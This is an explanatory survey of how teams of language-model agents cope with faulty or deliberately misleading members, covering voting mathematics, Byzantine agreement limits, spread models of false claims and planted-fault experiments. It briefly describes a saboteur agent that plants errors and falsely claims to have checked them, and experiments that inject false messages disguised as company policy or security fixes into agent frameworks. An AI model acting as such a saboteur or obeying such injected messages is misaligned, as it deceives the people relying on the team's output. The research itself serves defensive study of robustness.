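# How teams of language-model agents perform when some members are faulty

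## Teams of language-model agents, faulty members and measures of resilience

An agent is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and sometimes tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. A team is two or more agents that exchange messages and work towards a joint result. Developers build teams to divide large tasks, to try several approaches side by side and to let one agent check another's work. However, each member then relies on text the others wrote. When one member's output is wrong or deliberately misleading, the others may catch the error or carry it into the result. Researchers who study the resilience of these teams examine which of these happens and how much it depends on the team's organisation.

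### Agents, messages and aggregators

A shop might want a small program to calculate delivery charges: 5 euros for orders under 50 euros, and nothing for orders of 50 euros or more. A planner turns the request into a specification, a coder writes the program and a tester tries it on sample orders. Each role is only a paragraph of instructions that tells the model which part of the work to do, and the same model can fill all three. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a system with similar roles: an analyser, a coder and a tester. In their terms, a message is anything the agents pass to each other along the way, and the result is the final output.

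*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by four parts: the model, the actions it can take (tool calls, in this paper), a memory, and a decision function that maps the history so far to the next action. Each agent runs in a loop. The coder reads its history, chooses an action such as running a file, receives the output, and adds both to the history before choosing again. It receives the planner's specification as more text to read. Since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the oldest entries eventually drop out, and the shop's own wording may be lost with them.

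The aggregator turns the members' outputs into one result, and it can be an agent or a simple rule. In the shop's team, the tester makes the final decision about what goes out, while a team of five coders might take a majority vote. The simplest aggregator, which Kim and colleagues include for comparison, joins the members' outputs without comparing them, so any errors in those outputs remain in the result.

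*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team by a graph of who receives whose messages, a schedule of who speaks when, and the aggregation rule. The schedule matters because two teams with the same graph can behave quite differently if the members of one answer independently before reading each other's messages, while the members of the other speak in turn.

### Team structures and network shapes

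Huang and colleagues borrow three structures from management research. For the shop's team they look like this:

```
linear:        planner → coder → tester
flat:          planner ↔ coder ↔ tester ↔ planner
hierarchical:  planner → (coder ↔ tester)
```

In a linear team, work moves one way, so a tester who finds a wrong charge cannot ask the coder about it. In a flat team, all members exchange messages with each other as equals. A hierarchical team has a higher-level agent above members who exchange messages with each other. That agent may hand out the work, as the planner does here, or judge it at the end, as in one of the hierarchical systems in Huang and colleagues' sample, which puts a judge over two debaters. Their formal definitions do not quite match the arrows they draw. They define a hierarchical team as a tree without loops, which rules out the two-way exchange between coder and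 tester. They draw the flat team as a line of two-way arrows but define it as a graph with a link between every pair of members. The drawings above show the two-way exchange in the hierarchical team and all the links in the flat one.

For larger teams, researchers usually describe the communication network, the graph that shows which agents receive messages from which others, by its shape. These are the common shapes for five agents, A to E, with two-way links:

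| Shape | Links | Number of links | Longest route between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | 4 | 4 steps |
| Star | A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E | 4 | 2 steps |
| Ring | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–A | 5 | 2 steps |
| Complete | every pair | 10 | 1 step |

The chain and the star have the same number of links, but a false statement by A needs four handovers to reach everyone in the chain and only one in the star, where A also sits on every route between the others. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) treats the star (central routing) and the complete network (open deliberation) as the two extremes of coordination. Kim and colleagues call these "centralized" and "decentralized". They add a "hybrid", which is a star with some links between the outer members, and an "independent" team, whose members send their work to the aggregator and never see each other's.

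Papers on this subject name networks inconsistently. A ring may be called a cycle or a circle, and a complete network may be called fully connected. "Star" is more confusing because it refers to different graphs. *Topology Matters* (2025) distinguishes a pure star from a "star-ring", whose outer members are also linked to their neighbours. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has only a "star", but its figures suggest that this is the star-ring. It lists the network efficiency, which is the average over all pairs of agents of 1 divided by the distance between them, as 0.833 for six agents. A pure star of six has 5 pairs at distance 1 and 10 at distance 2, which gives (5 + 10 × ½) / 15 = 0.667. A star-ring of six has 10 pairs at distance 1 and 5 at distance 2, which gives (10 + 5 × ½) / 15 = 0.833.

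Comparisons between network shapes can also mix the effect of the links with the effect of the decision rule. In Chataigner and colleagues' set-up, the complete network and the mesh (where each of five agents receives messages from three others) decide by majority vote, while the star, the chain and the ring leave the decision to one designated agent. If a fault affects their ring and their complete network differently, either the links or the decision rule could be responsible.

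### Four kinds of fault

Suppose the program that reaches the tester waives the delivery charge only if the total is *greater than* 50 euros. A customer who spends exactly 50 euros would then pay for delivery when they should not. This error could have arisen in several ways.

The coder may usually handle such boundaries correctly and have slipped this once, so a second attempt would probably come out right. It may be a weak member, perhaps a small and cheap model, that gets boundaries wrong in one task out of three. It may be misleading the team deliberately, because somebody instructed it to plant errors that will escape notice, and claim to have checked the boundary carefully. Or the planner may have written "free delivery above 50 euros", and the coder, an honest member, adopted the planner's error by implementing exactly that.

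"Faulty agent" covers all of these, since it refers to any agent whose output is wrong or misleading, whatever the cause. An honest agent is one that follows its instructions, so an agent can be both honest and faulty. A Byzantine agent is a faulty agent that may do anything, including sending different specifications to the coder and the tester. The term comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease set out in 1982. Usage varies. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also counts agents that follow the protocol but make mistakes as Byzantine, and calls the rest adversarial.

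The tester receives the same line of code in all four cases. It may well find that the line is wrong if it has the shop's original request and tries an order of exactly 50 euros, but finding out why is harder. The tester would need a record of the coder's work over many tasks to tell a slip from a weak member, and it would need to see what the planner had sent to the coder to recognise an adopted error. Intent is even harder to detect, because an honest coder that had misread the specification could attach the same reassuring remark. Lee and colleagues assume that reliable members cannot tell honest error from manipulation, which seems fair for a team that has only the messages as evidence.

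A fault may lie in the messages between agents rather than in any agent. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish where a fault originates from how it appears to the receiving agent. If the planner's message read "free from 50 euros, counted after discounts" and its second half were lost in transit, the coder would receive "free from 50 euros", which still looks complete. A language model will usually act on an incomplete message, whereas conventional software often rejects one with a missing field.

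*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes an error as gaining authority each time an agent relays it. The tester reads "above 50" in the specification, the code and the coder's remark, which appear to be three confirmations but all stem from one slip by the planner. The right remedy also depends on the cause of the error. A retry may fix a slip, and a better model may replace a weak coder, but a new coder that receives the planner's faulty specification will most likely write the same line again.

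### Measuring the damage

If the shop's team completes 80 of 100 programming tasks correctly with no faulty members and 50 with a faulty coder, the performance drop is 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points. Resilience is the share of its fault-free performance that the team keeps, here 50 / 80 = 62.5%.

Suppose that adding a reviewer that reads every message raises the score with the faulty coder to 68. The recovered share, which is the part of the drop that the remedy reverses, is then (68 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 60%. This share can exceed 100% because a reviewer also corrects ordinary mistakes unrelated to the faulty coder. If the score rose to 83, for example, the recovered share would be 110%. The share is also sensitive to small changes when the original drop is small. If the drop was only 2 points, solving one extra task out of 100 counts as a recovery of 50%.

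Kim and colleagues measure error amplification by dividing the team's error rate by the error rate of a single agent working alone. If a lone agent fails on 25 tasks out of 100, the undisturbed team, which fails on 20, has a factor of 20 / 25 = 0.8, and the team with the faulty coder, which fails on 50, has a factor of 50 / 25 = 2. A factor above 1 means that the team makes more errors than the single agent. Kim and colleagues also use a similarly named "trace-level" factor, which estimates from the logs how much extra work the agents do because their coordination fails. A trace-level factor of 5 therefore does not mean five times as many wrong results.

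These measures can disagree about which team is better. Here are two invented teams, with the same lone agent as before:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Score without faults | 90 | 50 |
| Score with a faulty coder | 72 | 36 |
| Performance drop | 18 points | 14 points |
| Resilience | 80% | 72% |
| Error amplification with the faulty coder | 28 / 25 = 1.12 | 64 / 25 = 2.56 |

Team B has the smaller performance drop, but Team A does better on resilience and error amplification, and few people would choose Team B. A team that solves few tasks to begin with can lose only a few, so a small drop is meaningful only when considered alongside the starting score.

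All of these figures are based on totals, which can hide changes in individual results. If the faulty coder makes ten right results wrong while ten wrong results become right, the score stays at 80 and the performance drop is zero, although a fifth of the results have changed. Chataigner and colleagues therefore run the same cases with and without the fault and count how many final decisions differ. They also count the differences between pairs of fault-free runs, because language models vary from run to run. If two fault-free runs differ on 8 cases out of 100 and a run with the fault differs on 20, normal variation leaves about 12 of those differences unexplained.

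Some teams have no right answer to find and only need to agree. The usual distinction for these teams is between validity, meaning that the agreed value is permitted, and liveness, meaning that the group reaches a decision at all. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, permit only values that an honest agent proposed at the start. If three honest agents begin with 10, 20 and 30, agreeing on 20 is valid, but agreeing on 25 is invalid, even if 25 seems a sensible compromise. If they have not agreed when time runs out, liveness has failed.

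Suppose that in 100 runs, one group makes 60 valid decisions and 5 invalid ones and times out 35 times, while a second group makes 70 valid decisions and 30 invalid ones. The second group makes more valid decisions and has perfect liveness, since it never times out. But when the first group decides, it is right 92% of the time (60 out of 65), compared with 70% for the second. Which group is preferable depends on whether a wrong decision does more harm than no decision. For example, a shop can usually wait an extra day for a billing program more easily than it can refund a month of wrong charges.

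### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on how teams cope with faulty members. Mathematical results hold for every team that meets their assumptions, but much of the classical theory of agreement assumes members that follow a fixed rule, and *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) examines how far it carries over to prompted language models. In planted-fault experiments, researchers put an error or a faulty agent into a team because, as Zhou and colleagues explain for communication faults, many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for. These experiments can show how a given fault affects a given team, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Debate experiments study persuasion, especially whether an agent with the right answer gives it up. Agreement games have no task to solve, so a hard problem cannot explain a failure to agree. Records of unplanned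 errors come closest to practice, but they depend on what people chose to collect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which used AI tools to annotate 95 published failures, can trace how those runs went wrong but cannot give a failure rate, because it includes no successful runs. Trials of remedies measure how much of the damage a reviewer or a filter undoes, but only for the faults that the experimenters included. Apart from the mathematical results, all of this evidence is specific to the models tested. Huang and colleagues, for example, ran their teams on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

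## Mathematical limits on voting, divided work and agreement

Majority voting is the simplest protection against a faulty member. Suppose that seven agents vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the shop's program charges the right amount for an order of exactly 50 euros. Each agent answers without seeing the other votes and is right 80% of the time, and a short program counts the votes. The team is right when at least four agents are right. The probability of each outcome is the number of ways to pick the agents that are right, multiplied by the probability of any one such pick:

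```
4 right:  35 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³ = 0.115
5 right:  21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.275
6 right:   7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2  = 0.367
7 right:       0.8⁷        = 0.210
```

These add up to 0.967, so the team is right 96.7% of the time. The general result is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

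If two of the seven agents always vote for the wrong answer, the team still needs four right votes, but only five agents can supply them. The probability that exactly four of the five are right is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096, and the probability that all five are right is 0.8⁵ = 0.3277, so the team has a 73.7% chance of being right. If three agents always vote for the wrong answer, the other four must all be right, and the chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

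| Members that always vote wrong | Right votes needed from the rest | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 | 96.7% |
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 90.1% |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 73.7% |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 41.0% |

So two always-wrong members out of seven are enough to make the vote less accurate than a single honest agent. Adding two honest members, for a team of nine, raises the vote's accuracy to 85.2%. In a very large team, only the share of faulty members matters. Right votes outnumber wrong ones on average as long as always-wrong members make up less than 37.5% of the team, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

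An agent that is always wrong does more harm than one that guesses at random. If the two faulty agents guessed instead, the team would be right 90.4% of the time. An agent almost has to know the answers to get every yes-or-no question wrong, so the table describes a capable saboteur better than a weak model.

### When agents make the same mistakes

The figure of 96.7% depends on the agents erring independently. Suppose instead that all the agents get the same tenth of the questions wrong, and that on the rest each agent is independently right 8 times out of 9. A single agent is still right 80% of the time, but the majority of seven is right 89.6% of the time, and adding more agents cannot raise that above 90%.

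*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. If N agents are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, the share of right votes has this variance:

```
p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)
```

With ρ = 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the share of right votes settles at p and the majority is almost always right if p is above one half. With a positive ρ, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, so adding agents does not guarantee a more reliable majority. Accuracy can still approach 100%, depending on how the errors are spread across questions. For example, if each agent is independently right 90% of the time on half the questions and 70% on the other half, ρ is about 0.06, yet the majority of a large enough team is almost always right. The trap questions do limit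 accuracy, because every agent gets them wrong. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the limit when each agent's success depends on a hidden, normally distributed score and the scores are correlated between agents. If agents are right 80% of the time and their scores have a correlation of 0.4, the majority would be wrong on about 9% of questions even with an unlimited number of voters.

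Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and found that models often made the same errors. On Stanford's Helm, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even after the researchers allowed for the models' developer, architecture and size where they had those details. Replacing a team's weak members with strong ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

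Bad questions account for some of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions from the MMLU-Pro test that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 gave the same answer to one question, and 36 gave the same answer to each of six others, at least partly because of flaws in the test.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how overlapping errors affect a vote. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The nine-model vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, a vote of nine independent voters with the same error patterns was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on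 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Ambiguity seems to explain little of the gap, although Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which the annotators disagreed most. The simulation sorted items into three levels of human disagreement, and this explained only 7% of the gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with φ = 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models at that correlation cannot raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for judges whose errors are all equally correlated.

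The effective number of votes describes how much the votes vary, but it does not determine how accurate the majority is. In the example with trap questions, the error correlation is 0.44, so the seven agents count as 1.9 effective votes, but voting still raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. Correlation can also reduce the harm from faulty members. If two of the seven always vote wrong, the team is right 81.2% of the time, compared with 73.7% if the agents were independent, because correlation places many of the honest agents' errors on questions the team would have got wrong anyway.

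In the newest evidence, though, voting did worse than using the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. This comparison slightly favors the single model, since a developer would have to know beforehand which one is best. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With independent errors, a majority vote of 15 models would be right 95% of the time even if each model were right only 70% of the time.

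These studies compare different models. Independent errors are even less likely in a team that runs one model in every role. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls full independence unattainable even across different models, because they learn common biases from overlapping training data.

### Divided work

A vote can come out right even when a minority of the agents are wrong, but when a team divides a task and every part has to be right, one wrong part makes the whole task fail. If five agents each write one part of the shop's billing system, and each part has a 10% chance of being wrong, all five are right with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the system fails 41% of the time. A checker that catches three quarters of the wrong parts, has them corrected and never spoils a right one would lower each part's chance of being wrong to 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The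 system would then fail with probability 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%.

If one of the five members always gets its part wrong, the team fails every time without the checker and 32% of the time with it. Most of that 32% risk comes from the faulty member.

The preprint *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) bounds how much a team amplifies errors, relative to a single agent's failure rate on one part. The factor for n agents is at most n, or n(1 − d) if a checker catches a share d of the errors. For the billing system, the exact factor is 4.1 without a checker and 1.19 with one, and the bounds are 5 and 1.25. The bounds are higher because they add up the separate chances of failure, which counts a run with two wrong parts twice.

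Banu assumes that the workers err independently and that the checker's catch rate is the same for every part. The exact figures depend on independence, but the bounds hold without it, because the sum of the chances of failure is always a valid upper limit. If the five workers always went wrong on the same runs, the system would fail 10% of the time, and if no two ever went wrong together, it would fail 50% of the time. Shared mistakes therefore help a team that divides its work, although they usually weaken a vote.

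Mistakes that a worker shares with the checker are another matter. The catch rate has to hold for the errors that these particular workers make, and a developer who measured it on somebody else's errors may get a nasty surprise. Banu gives the probability that an error gets past the checker as

```
pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))
```

where p is the worker's error rate, q the checker's miss rate and ρ the correlation between the two. With p = 0.1, q = 0.25 and ρ = 0.3, an error survives in 6.4% of parts instead of 2.5%, and the billing system fails 28% of the time instead of 12%. At a correlation of about 0.58 the checker catches nothing at all. Banu recommends checks that fail for different reasons than the worker does, such as running the code, and cites a classic experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more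 often than independence predicts.

Banu cites the amplification factors that Kim, Gu and colleagues measured as support for the theorem, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. The theorem predicts that independent teams will have the higher factor. But most of those teams had three agents, for which the bound is 3, so the measured factor cannot be the quantity in the theorem, as Banu acknowledges.

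### Why three agents cannot tolerate one traitor

The voting described so far relies on a single count that everyone can trust. Agents that must agree among themselves face a further difficulty, because a faulty member can tell different things to different members. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved how many members are needed to overcome this. Lamport later wrote that, before the paper, people generally assumed a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor.

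The same researchers retold the problem two years later as a story about generals who besiege a city and communicate by messenger. In Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

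The shop's team can play the parts. The planner sends a specification to the coder and the tester, who then tell each other what they received. At most one of the three is faulty, and nobody knows which. The coder could be in either of these situations:

| | Tester is faulty | Planner is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Planner to coder | "free from 50" | "free from 50" |
| Planner to tester | "free from 50" | "free above 50" |
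| Tester's report to coder | "planner wrote above 50" | "planner wrote above 50" |

The coder receives the same messages in both columns. If the tester is faulty, the coder must follow the honest planner and use "from 50", so it must also use "from 50" when the planner is faulty. The same argument applies to the tester. In the right-hand column, it receives "above 50" from the planner and a conflicting report from the coder. Since the coder may be the faulty one, the tester must use "above 50", and the two honest agents end up with different specifications. The 1980 paper proves that more rounds of messages do not help. Lamport and colleagues refer readers to that proof and warn against trusting informal arguments like this one, since equally plausible ones have "proved" false results.

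The result extends to larger teams. Suppose a method let 3f agents tolerate f faulty ones. Three agents could then run that method by each simulating f of the agents. One traitor among the three would control only f simulated agents, which the method can handle, so three agents could tolerate one traitor. Since they cannot, tolerating f faults requires at least 3f + 1 agents.

Four agents are enough to reach agreement when one is faulty. Suppose a reviewer joins the shop's team, and the planner sends its specification to the coder, the tester and the reviewer. Each of the three passes on what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three versions it holds. If the reviewer is faulty, the coder and the tester each hold two true copies and at most one false one. If the planner is faulty and sends three different versions, the other agents are all honest, so they hold the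 same three versions, find no majority and use the same default.

Tolerating f faults takes f + 1 rounds of messages. To distribute one agent's value, the last round alone can take 6 messages among four agents and 120 among seven. With only 3f + 1 agents, the method of Lamport and colleagues also needs a link between every pair, which rules out chains, stars and rings. A different condition, graph robustness, applies to agents that repeatedly average their neighbours' values. Even when agreement only has to be approximate, as with generals who must attack within ten minutes of each other, more than two thirds of the generals must still be loyal.

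### Signatures and trusted counters

The argument about three agents relies on the tester being able to lie about what the planner wrote. A digital signature prevents this because only the sender can produce it and anyone can check it. The coder and the tester each forward the signed message they received from the planner to the other. If the planner signed two different specifications, each agent now has both, knows that the planner is faulty and can apply the same default.

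Pease and colleagues showed that, with signatures, honest agents can obtain the same values no matter how many of the others are faulty. Lamport's note instead gives 2f + 1 as the number of agents sufficient to tolerate f faulty ones. The two results are compatible if the agents then vote on the values. Signatures ensure that all honest agents have the same list of values, but a majority vote over that list reflects the honest agents' values only if they outnumber the faulty ones.

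A trusted program that counts votes needs 2f + 1 agents for a similar reason. Each agent sends one vote to the program, so a faulty agent can't tell its colleagues different things, and every agent receives the same result. The f + 1 honest votes then outnumber the f faulty ones, provided that the honest votes agree. This guarantee doesn't require the agents' errors to be independent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* proves a version of it for committees of models: if more than half of the models each stay correct under every permitted change to the input, so does the vote.

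Majority voting also depends on the honest majority being right. The seven voters with three saboteurs satisfy 2f + 1 exactly, but they are right only 41% of the time. The votes must also be counted correctly. A short program is a reasonable choice for this, but an agent that reads the votes and writes a verdict is another member that can fail, and honest voters can't overrule its verdict, however many of them there are.

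Agreement does not guarantee a correct result. If the planner misread the shop's request and sent "free above 50" to everyone, the team can meet both of Lamport and colleagues' conditions and still build the wrong program. They make the same point about a faulty sensor. Their method can ensure that all processors use the same reading, but it cannot make the reading meaningful. They suggest using several sensors. In the shop's case, that would mean letting more than one agent read the original request, which helps to the extent that the agents do not all misread it in the same way.

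### Which assumptions fail for language models

The classical proofs are about processors that run fixed programs, but some of their assumptions are easy to satisfy in a team of language-model agents. The software that passes messages can record who sent what, detect when a message fails to arrive and attach signatures. It has to forward the original text, though, because a signature on a planner agent's message does not verify a coder agent's paraphrase of it.

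The assumption that honest members carry out the procedure correctly is much less likely to hold. An agent told to take the majority of three specifications may instead choose the most persuasive one or merge them. Developers can avoid this by having ordinary code do the counting and relaying. When agents must reach agreement by talking, no theorem guarantees that the honest ones will succeed, so Berdoz and colleagues study the question by experiment.

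Voting also assumes that honest members with the same input produce the same output. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two honest coders may write different correct programs, and counting identical texts would then yield no majority. Voting works for answers such as "yes" or "12.50 euros". For longer texts, someone has to decide which outputs count as the same answer, and if another model does that, its errors also affect the result.

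Perhaps the least realistic assumption is a fixed limit on the number of faults. Under the 3f + 1 rule, seven agents can tolerate two faults. If every wrong answer counts as a fault, as in Lee and colleagues' usage, seven independent agents that are each right 80% of the time exceed that limit on 14.8% of questions, even if none is malicious. Correlated errors make this more likely on the hardest questions, where all seven may be wrong at once. The number of faults can also grow while the team is talking because an honest agent, unlike a conventional processor, can become faulty by reading a false message, finding it convincing and repeating it.

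Experiments with language models cannot refute these mathematical bounds. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that their teams often exceeded the one-third limit. However, the faulty members were mostly weaker models, and the limit concerns what the worst possible traitors could do.

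## Mathematical models of how one error spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a false claim passes from one agent to another, using the kind of equation that epidemiologists apply to infections.

### The spread equation

The model follows a single false claim, such as "delivery is free only above 50 euros" in the shop's program. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or depends on it. A coder that writes `total > 50` has adopted the claim even without mentioning the rule, but a tester that quotes the claim to reject it has not.

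Each agent i has a probability sᵢ(t) of holding the claim in round t. The transmission chance β is the probability that a message from an agent that holds the claim makes a reader adopt it. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round, whether it forgets, corrects itself or checks an outside source. The next round then follows from the current one:

```
sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π (1 − β sⱼ(t))]
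```

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that do not hold it yet. The product Π runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. It gives the chance that none of these agents convinces agent i, assuming each message is an independent attempt. The average of sᵢ(t) over the team is the coverage, the expected share of agents that hold the claim.

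Suppose one of five agents in a complete network holds the claim, with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.1. After one round, the first agent still holds it with probability 0.9 and each of the others holds it with probability 0.3, so coverage rises from 20% to (0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 5 = 42%. After two rounds it is 64%.

### When a small error grows

While every sᵢ is small, the equation becomes much simpler. Almost all agents are still free of the claim, so 1 − sᵢ is close to 1, and the chance that at least one message succeeds is close to the sum of the separate chances. With two neighbours that each hold the claim with probability 0.1 and β = 0.3, for example, the exact chance is 1 − 0.97² = 0.0591 and the sum is 0.06. This leaves

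```
sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β × (sum of sⱼ(t) over the agents that i reads)
```

The spectral radius ρ of the network measures how fast the sums grow. If every agent starts with the number 1 and each round replaces it with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads, ρ is the factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. In a complete network of five, every agent's number goes from 1 to 4 to 16, so ρ is 4. In a two-way star of five, the numbers for the hub and each outer agent go from (1, 1) to (4, 1) to (4, 4) to (16, 4). They grow by a factor of 4 every two rounds, so ρ is 2. In a one-way chain of five, the first agent reads nobody, so its number drops to 0 in the first round. The second agent's number drops to 0 in the second round, and all the numbers are 0 after five rounds, so ρ is 0.

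In the long run, a small error is multiplied by 1 − δ + βρ each round. It grows if this factor exceeds 1, which means βρ > δ. With a transmission chance of 0.1 and a recovery rate of 0.3, the condition separates the networks clearly:

| Five agents | Spectral radius ρ | βρ | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

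### The fit to four small networks

To test the equation, Xie and colleagues ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times per network. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained that exact word. They then fitted the equation's β and δ to the average coverage in each round.

| Network | β | δ | Spectral radius | Is βρ > δ? | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
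| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | yes | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | no | 92% |
| Chain with random reverse links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0, or 1 to 1.73 | depends on the links drawn | 82% |
| Complete network | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | yes | 98% |

The fitted curves are close to the averages, typically missing by 3 to 7 percentage points. The growth condition is much less accurate, since the chain doesn't meet it and still reached 92%. The paper calls this network "layered", but the links listed in its appendix run only from each agent to the next, so there is no feedback.

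The chain reached 92% because an error needs only four handovers to pass through five agents, and each handover nearly always passed it on. With the fitted values and the error starting at the first agent, the spread equation gives 93% coverage after four rounds. The condition's prediction is correct for the very long run, because the first agent would eventually drop the codeword and no other agent could pass it back. But at a recovery rate of 0.5% per round, the first agent would need about 138 rounds to reach an even chance of having dropped it.

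The other networks meet the condition at every fitted value of β and δ. Any network in which an agent's words can come back to it through others has a spectral radius of at least 1, so an error grows whenever β is larger than δ. The smallest fitted β is about 15 times the largest fitted δ. The condition would help a developer choose between a star and a complete network only if agents dropped false claims fairly often.

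It is hard to tell from this experiment whether they do. The codeword had no meaning, so no agent had a reason to doubt it, and copying it differs from believing a false claim. Xie and colleagues also stopped tracking a trial once all five agents were infected and counted it as fully infected for the remaining rounds. No agent in those trials could then recover, which pushes the fitted δ towards zero.

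The fitted β is also doubtful, especially for the chain. The fit gives every agent the same starting probability, the team's average coverage in the first round. The first agent in a chain reads nobody, so its probability in the model can never rise above that average. In the experiment, the codeword must usually have started with that agent, because one planted further down could have reached at most four of the five agents (80%). The fitted value of 0.92 therefore compensates for a wrong starting point as well as describing the effect of the messages.

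A close fit to an average curve is weak evidence for the mechanism that produced it. An average coverage of 50% could mean that every agent holds the claim half the time, or that the claim spreads to every agent in half the runs and dies out in the rest. Here the researchers also fitted two parameters to only four averages per network. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted similar equations to the spread of alarm in a simulated evacuation shelter. It found that individual runs did not determine the transmission and recovery rates, although the ratio between them was fairly stable.

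Predicting cases not used to fit the model is a harder test. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each task with and without a planted error, measured how much each agent's input and output changed, and chained these responses along the workflow to predict the change in the final output. On new questions, the predicted ranking of conditions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ranking across three Qwen models, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored the intermediate steps. However, the predicted sizes of the changes were hardly better than that method's. The approach follows an error through a finite number of steps, so it needs no growth condition and works for both chains and networks with loops.

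A spread model also leaves out the new mistakes that agents make along the way. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, update a set of values over 12 steps in a chain, a star and a complete network. The chain had the smallest spectral radius, computed from a related matrix, but accumulated about 1.7 times as much error as the other two. They attribute this to each agent in the chain adding its own small error to the previous agent's, while the other teams combined four answers at every step. This is a single counterexample from only three networks, but it concerns the ordinary mistakes that most teams will have to deal with.

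### Six frameworks and the effect of starting at a hub

Xie and colleagues also ran teams of three or four agents on six open-source frameworks. In one set of runs, with no attack, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the instructions of the agent that starts the work, which in a star is the hub. In a second set, they acted as an attacker who inserts one false message disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix, and counted the runs in which the error reached the final result.

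| Framework | Network | Final coverage, outdated notice | Infected results, disguised attack | β (attack) | δ (attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | chain | 89% | 96% | 0.985 | 0.002 |
| MetaGPT | chain | 100% | 94% | 0.593 | 0.000 |
| LangGraph | star | 100% | 99.7% | 0.470 | 0.000 |
| CrewAI | star | 100% | 42% | 0.220 | 0.020 |
| AutoGen | complete | 100% | 99% | 0.363 | 0.002 |
| CAMEL | complete | 100% | 99.7% | 0.270 | 0.010 |

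The outdated notice reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, even though the teams included reviewers. However, the notice was part of the first agent's instructions, which an agent is supposed to follow. An honest agent's own mistake doesn't have the authority of an instruction, so other agents may be quicker to question it.

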